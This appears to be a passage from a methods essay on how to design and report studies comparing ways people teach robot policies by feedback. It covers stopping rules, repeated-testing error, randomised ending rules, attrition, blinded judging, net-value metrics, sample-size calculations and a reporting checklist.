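P(fewer than j successes in r tries, each with probability t) ≥ 0.95

The review then has at least a 95% chance of reaching its target. For a target of 80%, the numbers are:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Simple 80% rule | Corrected rule |
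|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 14 |
| 30 | 24 | 28 |
| 50 | 40 | 45 |
| 158 | 127 | 135 |
| 457 | 366 | 380 |

A small sample takes little work to label but can make the review much more work, because the reviewers have to find nearly all of the sample before they can stop. For one category of news articles, the highest review effort in 100 trials was 14 times as high with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30. When the rule requires reviewers to find every document in the sample, one labelling error can also greatly prolong the review.

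A researcher could test a robot on randomly chosen situations that the teacher has not seen, and have people judge the results. This test would not depend on a reward model, so it could detect chipped plates. However, the correction by Lewis and colleagues relies on documents staying found. A policy can lose a skill after further training, so a robot's score can rise above the target by luck and then fall again.

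Some newer rules for document review stop the review once the evidence is sufficient for a decision, even if many relevant documents remain unread. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tested this approach on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. The better of its rules stops when a 95% confidence interval for a test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen level. For questions about sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test detects, this rule skipped 74% of documents but led to a different decision from the full evidence in 7.4% of cases. An older rule, which stops when relevant documents become rarer, skipped 75% and led to a different decision in only 1.9%. For questions about false alarms, the new rule skipped more documents (85% compared with 75%) but again led to more wrong decisions (3.0% compared with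 0.7%). Its main advantage was that it more often continued the review when the evidence was too weak for a confident decision.

*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further by weighing the expected benefit of a better decision against the cost of reading more. Bıyık and colleagues take a similar approach, but they measure the value of information in bits rather than by its effect on a decision.

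### Repeated tests and false passes

Fletcher and Stevenson recalculate the confidence interval after every relevant study, which may explain some of the wrong decisions. A 95% interval has its stated reliability only if it is checked once, at a point planned in advance. Repeated checks make a lucky result more likely, as they do for a teacher who stops after five successes in a row.

A policy that should fail can still pass a longer test if it is tested repeatedly. Suppose a researcher wants to reject any policy with a true success rate of 80% or less, and passes a policy that succeeds in at least 19 of 20 attempts. A policy with a true success rate of 80% has a 6.9% chance of passing one test, but a 51% chance of passing at least one of ten.

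The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the planned tests. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% across ten tests, each test can have at most a 0.5% chance of one. The researcher could require 24 successes in 24 attempts, but a good policy that succeeds 95% of the time would then pass only 29% of tests. Requiring 48 successes in 50 attempts also meets the limit, and the good policy would pass 54% of the time. At 25 seconds per attempt, as in Sena and Howard's plant-tray study, ten 50-attempt tests would take about three and a half hours.

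More efficient corrections account for the overlap between successive checks on a growing set of results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one for comparing two robot policies. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials, and the method spreads a total error of 5% evenly over all the possible stopping points. In their simulations, repeating an ordinary statistical test after each trial exceeded the 5% limit, while the corrected method stayed within it.

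Real robots folding a towel succeeded 56% of the time with one policy and 92% with another. The corrected method detected this difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the planned maximum, instead of the 50 the researchers ran. When two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded 68% and 76% of the time, 100 trials per policy were not enough to reach a decision. *AnyRank* (2026) extends this type of testing to rankings of several policies.

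These methods assume that each policy stays the same during its trials. Because teaching changes the policy, researchers would have to test saved copies and divide the permitted error among them. The rule of Trinh and colleagues also involves a check after every demonstration. If its assumptions about the teacher and the possible rewards are correct, checking often does not by itself make its probabilities unreliable. But its allowance for sampling error covers only one check, so the chance of getting at least one unusually low bound increases over a long session.

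A rule that prevents false passes may not find the best policy. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) describes an automated system that trains and tests a robot policy, keeping a new version only if it improves by a sufficient margin. A stricter margin reduced false promotions from 0.005–0.021 per run to 0.001. Yet in the one series of policies that Yu used to compare selection methods, keeping the last version gave a success rate 5.6 to 10 percentage points higher than any method that selected a version by its test results.

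## A study design that measures feedback cost and final quality together

Someone who trains a robot at home will decide when to stop, but automatic stopping rules remove that decision from the teacher. To measure both how fast a method learns and when people stop training with it, researchers can randomly assign each teacher a method and a rule for when training ends, and test the policy throughout training.

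Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) came close to this design in *InterPReT*. They asked 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, to teach a simulated race car. Half taught only by driving the car. The other half could also type instructions, such as to slow down at turns, which a language model used to build the structure of the policy. Each person decided when to stop, after testing the car at least four times.

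| Average | Driving only | Driving and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Driving demonstrated | 9,699 time steps | 5,455 time steps |
| Time to complete the task | 28.5 minutes | 35.9 minutes |
| Speed score on the training track | 49.6 | 51.5 |

People who could give instructions demonstrated 44% less driving (p = 0.02), and their cars scored about 8 points higher on ten new tracks. If both methods learned equally fast from driving, less driving would not have produced better policies, so this is good evidence of a real difference in learning. But these teachers may not have saved any time, since they took 26% longer on average, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

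The experiment does not show how large the difference in learning was, because the two groups stopped at different points and Zhu and colleagues scored the earlier versions of the policy only for the group with instructions.

### Assigning the method and the ending rule

The simplest version of the design has four groups of teachers:

| | Fixed budget | Own decision |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 responses | Teacher stops at any point up to 160 |
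| Method B | 80 responses | Teacher stops at any point up to 160 |

The fixed-budget groups show how quickly each method learns, and the own-decision groups show when people stop and how good the policy is by then. A small pilot study can establish how many responses people choose to give, and the budget should be larger than most people's number. If a teacher in an own-decision group reaches 160 responses, their stopping point is censored.

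Medical researchers use a similar design to study patients' preferences. In the trials that *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* describes, researchers first randomly assign patients to one of two groups. Patients in one group get a random treatment, and those in the other may choose. *Examining the influence of treatment preferences on attrition, adherence and outcomes* explains that this first step makes the groups comparable at the start. In the teaching study, everyone gets a random method, and choice applies only to when training ends.

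Researchers should assign teachers to groups after they have practised with the controls. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) explains that losing people before the treatment reduces how widely the results apply, while losing them afterwards can bias the comparison itself.

The sessions should differ only in the ending rule, so the program should ask for feedback equally often in all of them. In the experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 93% of ratings were positive when the system prompted people, compared with 78% when people chose when to respond. The volunteered ratings were also a much better guide to how safe people said they had felt near the robot. If the program prompted only the fixed-budget groups, the prompts would make their feedback differ from the other groups' feedback.

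### Testing the saved policies

The program saves a copy of the policy after every response. Researchers later test the copies in situations the teacher did not watch, using the same situations for every method. They do not show the teacher the scores, because the teacher could then continue training until the score was high enough.

Knox, Taylor and Stone tested policies this way in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*. Sixteen students taught simulated tasks by demonstration and by reward and punishment, and after each teaching episode the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes without the teacher. In Mountain Car, policies learned from demonstrations did much worse than the demonstrations, so a teacher who judged by the demonstrations would have been too optimistic about the policy. In a pole-balancing task, policies learned from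 reward and punishment did better than the behaviour the teacher had just watched.

Tests with a real robot take much longer. If each attempt takes 25 seconds, as in Sena and Howard's plant-tray study, 100 attempts with every copy from a 65-response session would take about 46 hours. Testing only the untrained policy, every tenth copy and the last one would take about five and a half hours.

Luck in training can also affect a policy. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study with human raters in which the researchers accounted for this by training five times on the same feedback. In an interactive session, retraining on the recorded responses only roughly shows the effect of luck, because the teacher would have responded differently to a different policy.

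The program should log time as well as queries, including the time teachers spend watching the robot, reading and resting. Teachers can rate their workload at the end with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. The ratings are easier to interpret in the fixed-budget groups, since a teacher who stops early may report less effort only because the session was short. Researchers should choose their measures before they start. In the study with human raters, the workload questionnaire was added partway through, so the first three participants never completed it.

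### Questions at the stopping point

As soon as the teacher stops, and before they see any results, the program asks why. The options should include that the robot is good enough, that it has stopped improving, that the teacher is tired or bored, and that they have run out of time. Teachers can choose several reasons but should mark the main one.

The program then asks for an estimate, such as "Out of 100 new dishes, how many would the robot load correctly?" A's teacher would answer about 80, but the true figure is 65.

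A teacher's estimate of performance is more useful in the same units as the test than as a general rating. Zhu and colleagues asked teachers to rate how well they expected their cars to drive. Teachers who had given instructions expected better driving on the training track than the other group did. Their expectations for new tracks were not significantly higher, although their cars were faster there. These ratings suggest that the teachers missed an advantage of the method, but a rating can't show by how much a teacher overestimated or underestimated the car.

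Teachers may not know whether their latest feedback helped. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied this less than how machines learn from people. To test whether a teacher can tell, researchers can show them the final policy and a copy from 20 responses earlier, in random order, and ask which is better.

### Asking some teachers to continue

After these questions, the program picks half of the own-decision teachers at random and prompts those who stopped before 80 responses to continue to 80. If A's teacher agrees, the policy's quality will rise from 0.65 to 0.86, which shows that more feedback would have helped. If the quality had stayed at 0.65, stopping at 42 responses would not have reduced it.

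The choice must be random because volunteers would probably be the most patient teachers. Lo and colleagues describe a similar method in which survey researchers follow up a random sample of the people who dropped out.

Being asked to continue can change how people teach. A teacher might take the request as a hint that the robot is not ready and look harder for mistakes, or might resent it and answer carelessly. Someone who expects the request might stop early to save energy for it. Researchers can reduce these problems if they:

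- tell everyone beforehand how long the session could last, but not that some people will receive a request to continue;
- explain that the choice is random and has nothing to do with the robot's performance;
- pay for the extra time.

The fixed-budget groups provide a check because their teachers pass 42 responses without being asked to continue. Researchers can compare the policies of the whole randomly chosen half at 80 responses, including those of teachers who got there unasked, with the fixed-budget policies at the same point. If the scores are similar, the request probably did little harm. If the randomly chosen half scores lower, the cause could be the interruption or a loss of interest after the teacher had decided to stop. Some teachers will refuse to continue, and the study should report how many.

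### Keeping abandoned sessions

Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, showed that participants who quit a study can create a false result. In one of their examples, described in Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, 36% of the people who had to justify their views on gun control in writing quit, while nobody quit the comparison group. Most of those who quit were opponents of gun control, so writing a justification seemed to make people more supportive of gun restrictions.

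Many researchers ignore this problem. Lo and colleagues checked 131 articles in a journal of experimental political science and found that 60% did not mention dropouts at all. Of the 33 that reported some, only three clearly accounted for them in the analysis. Lo and colleagues recommend a graph that shows when people left each group.

Saving policies makes abandoned sessions much easier to analyse. If a teacher in an own-decision group leaves after 30 responses, the researchers still have the count and the policy, and lack only the answers to the final questions. If a teacher in a fixed-budget group leaves early, the researchers do not know what the quality would have been after 80 responses, but they can set limits on it. Suppose 57 of 63 teachers finish with an average quality of 0.86, and the other six leave with an average of 0.40. The group's average would be 0.82 if those six policies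 had not improved further, and 0.87 if they had become perfect. The lower limit assumes that more feedback would not have made the policies worse, but some policies in Merker and colleagues' simulations did get worse after the first few questions.

Researchers should also be careful about excluding people because of their results. Zhu and colleagues removed a participant whose car scored 7.3, slightly less than a car that only steered left. Perhaps this person did not try, but if a method sometimes produces useless policies, the paper should report that. Including the score would have lowered the average of that participant's group by about 2.4 points, more than the 1.9-point difference between the groups on the training track. Coroiu and colleagues left out four people who gave no feedback. If all four were in the group that could choose when to respond, including them would reduce that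 group's average from 5.2 responses to 4.5. In such cases, a paper should give the results both with and without the excluded people.

### Judging behaviour without a reward function

Some tasks, such as tidying someone's own living room, have no programmed score, so people have to judge the final policy. On a later day, the teacher can watch unlabeled clips of new situations in random order and decide whether each result is acceptable. The clips show the teacher's final policy, an earlier copy of it, and robots that other people trained with the other method. A policy's quality score is the share of its clips that the teacher accepts.

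Outside judges rate the same clips, using the teacher's written description of the goal. If the judges approve of a clip but the teacher does not, the teacher may have a preference that the description left out, and the teacher's verdict should count because it is their own living room. If the judges object to something the teacher accepted, such as a scratched table, the researchers should point it out and ask the teacher again.

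Neither the teacher nor the judges should know which method produced a clip. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical research, found some evidence that assessors who know which treatment a patient received overestimate its benefits. One study of subjective ratings estimated the exaggeration at 0.2 standard deviations. If quality scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, a bias of that size would add 0.04 to the favoured method's score. Teachers may recognise their own robot anyway, so researchers should ask them to guess which clips show it, and should report how often the guesses were right.

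### Separating learning from stopping

Suppose that researchers run this study with Methods A and B, which learn equally fast, and that all teachers who use the same method behave alike.

| | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget: quality after 42 responses | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Fixed budget: quality after 65 responses | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Own decision: responses at the stop | 42 | 65 | 23 |
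| Own decision: quality at the stop | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Own decision: teacher's estimate of quality | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

B's final policy is better by 0.15. The researchers can split this gap into two parts:

- stopping: B's quality at 65 responses − B's quality at 42 = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15
- learning: B's quality at 42 responses − A's quality at 42 = 0.65 − 0.65 = 0

The entire gap comes from when the teachers stopped rather than from differences in learning. The teachers' estimates show that A's teachers stopped sooner because they thought their robots were as good as B's.

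In most real comparisons, the gap in final quality will come partly from learning and partly from stopping. Method C's tired teacher stopped after 40 responses with a quality of 0.39, 0.41 below B's final policy. B had a quality of 0.63 after 40 responses, so 0.24 of the gap comes from learning and 0.17 from stopping. Comparing the methods at 65 responses gives almost the same split here, but the two splits could differ if the learning curves had different shapes, so it is best to report both.

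Real teachers using the same method will stop at different points, so the scores for a given number of responses should come from the fixed-budget groups. In the groups where teachers decide when to stop, the average after 60 responses covers only the teachers who have not stopped yet.

The paper should include a graph of quality against feedback for the fixed-budget groups, and a second graph that plots final quality against the amount of feedback for each teacher who decided when to stop. Averages alone can hide differences between robots. An average quality of 0.65 could mean that every robot scored 0.65, or that half scored 0.90 and half scored 0.40.

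The share of teachers whose policy reaches a criterion, such as 0.80, is also useful. It should be calculated from everyone who started with the method, including those who left. A weak policy can pass one test by luck, so researchers can require the next copy they test to pass as well.

### What a response is worth

B's teachers get a better policy but give more feedback. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a response, which researchers can express in units of quality:

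net value = quality − price × number of responses

| Price of one response | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 0.005 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.0065 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 0.010 | 0.23 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

B's 23 extra responses raise quality by 0.15, an average of about 0.0065 each, or two-thirds of a plate in every hundred. B is therefore worth the extra feedback to an owner who would give one more response for that gain. In a household that uses 40 plates a day, B's robot would make six fewer mistakes a day. Most owners would probably think that worth 23 more responses, but someone who needs the robot for a single evening might not.

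These values depend on both the method and when its teachers stop. A and B have the same learning curve, so they would be equally valuable at any price if their teachers stopped at the same point. At a price of 0.01, the best time to stop is after about 37 responses. A's teacher, who overestimated the robot, happened to stop near that point.

Health economists make the same calculation when they compare treatments, except that they put a price on the benefit. *Cost-Effectiveness of Inter-Professional Collaboration to Reduce Hospitalisations in Nursing Home Residents* calculates the net value for each participant at prices from €0 to €250,000 for a year of life in full health, then shows how likely the programme is to be worthwhile at each price. Researchers can do the same with data from a teaching study, setting the price per minute instead of per response if responses take longer with some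 methods than with others.

### Ratios that reward early stopping

Some researchers divide performance by effort instead. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed a measure called return on human effort for fleets of robots that get help from remote workers. Apart from a factor that adjusts for the number of robots and people, the formula is

return on human effort = total reward / (1 + human time)

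The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when nobody helps. *IIFL* (2023) uses the same measure for fleets whose human helpers do the task in different ways.

The ratio makes more sense for a fleet than for a single training session. In the simulations by Hoque and colleagues, 100 robots worked for a fixed period, so if help ended too early, the robots kept losing reward until the period ended. The researchers also reported completed tasks, resets and idle time, which help readers see whether a high ratio came from good work or from very little help. They treat a rising ratio as a sign that the policy is improving faster than human time is adding up, but the ratio would also rise if the robots stopped getting help and kept working at the same standard.

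If researchers apply the formula to the final quality of one policy, it can reward stopping early, as Sena and Howard's efficiency measure can. A ranks above B, as it does on quality per response. A robot that could load 30% of plates correctly before any teaching would score 0.30, about 20 times A's score of 0.65 / 43 = 0.015.

The ranking even depends on the unit used to count feedback. Hoque and colleagues measure human time in hundreds of steps. If researchers count feedback in hundreds of responses, A scores 0.65 / 1.42 = 0.46 and B scores 0.80 / 1.65 = 0.48, so B ranks first.

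Dividing the extra feedback by the extra quality causes a different problem, because opposite choices give the same ratio. B needs 23 more responses than A for 0.15 more quality, a ratio of about 153, and moving from B to A gives the same ratio because both differences change sign. *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* explains that net value avoids this kind of confusion and still works when the difference in benefit is zero.

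### How many teachers the study needs

To compare the average quality of two groups, the approximate number of teachers is

teachers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a difference of 0.10, the required sample is 2 × 7.84 × 4 = 62.7, rounded up to 63 teachers per group.

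Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022), in *Have I Got the Power?*, use a slightly more exact method and get 64 people per group for a difference of the same relative size. With only 30 per group, the power falls to about 47.5%. They also found that only five of 68 experimental papers from two robotics conferences reported a power calculation.

Errors in the test scores increase the number of teachers a study needs. Researchers need about 67 teachers per group if they test each final policy in 100 situations, and about 78 if they test it in 25. Longer tests are worthwhile when teachers are harder to find than robot time.

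With 63 teachers in each of the four groups, the study needs 252 people to compare the methods under each ending rule. Showing that the gap between methods depends on the ending rule requires more people, because that calculation combines the errors of four averages. Detecting a change of 0.10 in the gap requires 126 teachers per group, or 504 in total. For A and B, the gap changes by 0.15, from 0 with a fixed budget to 0.15 when teachers decide, so 56 per group would be enough, or 224 in total.

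Few studies are this large. Half of the twenty publications that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed were pilot studies with fewer than 25 people. With 12 teachers per group, a study can reliably detect a difference in quality only if it is about 0.23 or larger. Bartlett and colleagues think small studies can be worth publishing if researchers report the power and avoid strong claims, since a significant result from a small study often exaggerates the effect.

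A team with few participants could drop the groups that decide for themselves when to stop, and add a button that means "I would stop here". Teachers press it when they think the robot is finished, then keep teaching until they reach the fixed budget. This gives a full learning curve and a stopping point from the same person, but the stopping point is less realistic because pressing the button doesn't end the session.

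### Teaching twice, and payment

Researchers can also recruit fewer participants by having each teacher use both methods. If teachers' results with the two methods correlate at 0.5, about 32 people instead of 126 are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 under one ending rule.

The order of the methods can then distort the result. Knox, Taylor and Stone decided the order with a simulated coin toss, and by chance 14 of 16 students taught the pole-balancing task by reward and punishment first and by demonstration second. Demonstration did better overall in both tasks, but there was almost no difference between the methods when the researchers looked only at the one each student used second. The study was too small for firm conclusions. Assigning equal numbers of students to each order would have avoided the imbalance.

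Equal numbers do not stop the first session from affecting the second. Someone who has seen B's robot load 80% of plates may expect the same from A's robot and train it for longer. Teachers also get tired. In the study by Kompatscher and colleagues, a visit with two 21-minute sessions lasted about two hours. For questions about stopping, it is safer to use each teacher once or to treat the first session as the main result.

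Payment affects stopping too. Zhu and colleagues paid $15 plus a bonus of up to $5 that depended on how fast the final policy drove. A quality bonus encourages people to continue, a flat fee encourages them to finish quickly, and hourly pay encourages them to take their time. A bonus also gives feedback a monetary value. If it pays five cents per percentage point of quality, B's extra 15 points earn the teacher 75 cents, or about three cents per response. All groups should get the same payment terms, but a larger study could vary the bonus at random to see how much it changes the stopping point.

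### A minimum reporting list for small studies

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised medical trials. It covers how many people each group lost and why, who the analysis includes, and how the researchers handled missing data. A small teaching study can use a shorter list. Saving the policies is especially important because researchers can test them years later but cannot recreate them if they are lost.

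- The exact instructions about when to stop, the payment, and any minimum or maximum amount of feedback.
- The number of people who started with each method, abandoned a session or refused to continue, and the number the researchers excluded, with reasons.
- The queries, responses and minutes for each teacher, including time spent watching and reading.
- The quality of each final policy in situations the teacher did not watch, and the number of test attempts.
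- The quality of both methods after the same amount of feedback.
- Each teacher's main reason for stopping and their estimate of the policy's quality.
- The workload ratings, and how much feedback each teacher had given by then.
- The order in which teachers used the methods, with separate results for the first session.
- Who judged the behaviour, and whether they knew which method produced it.
- The smallest difference in quality that the study could reliably detect.
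- The price of a response at which the ranking of the methods changes.
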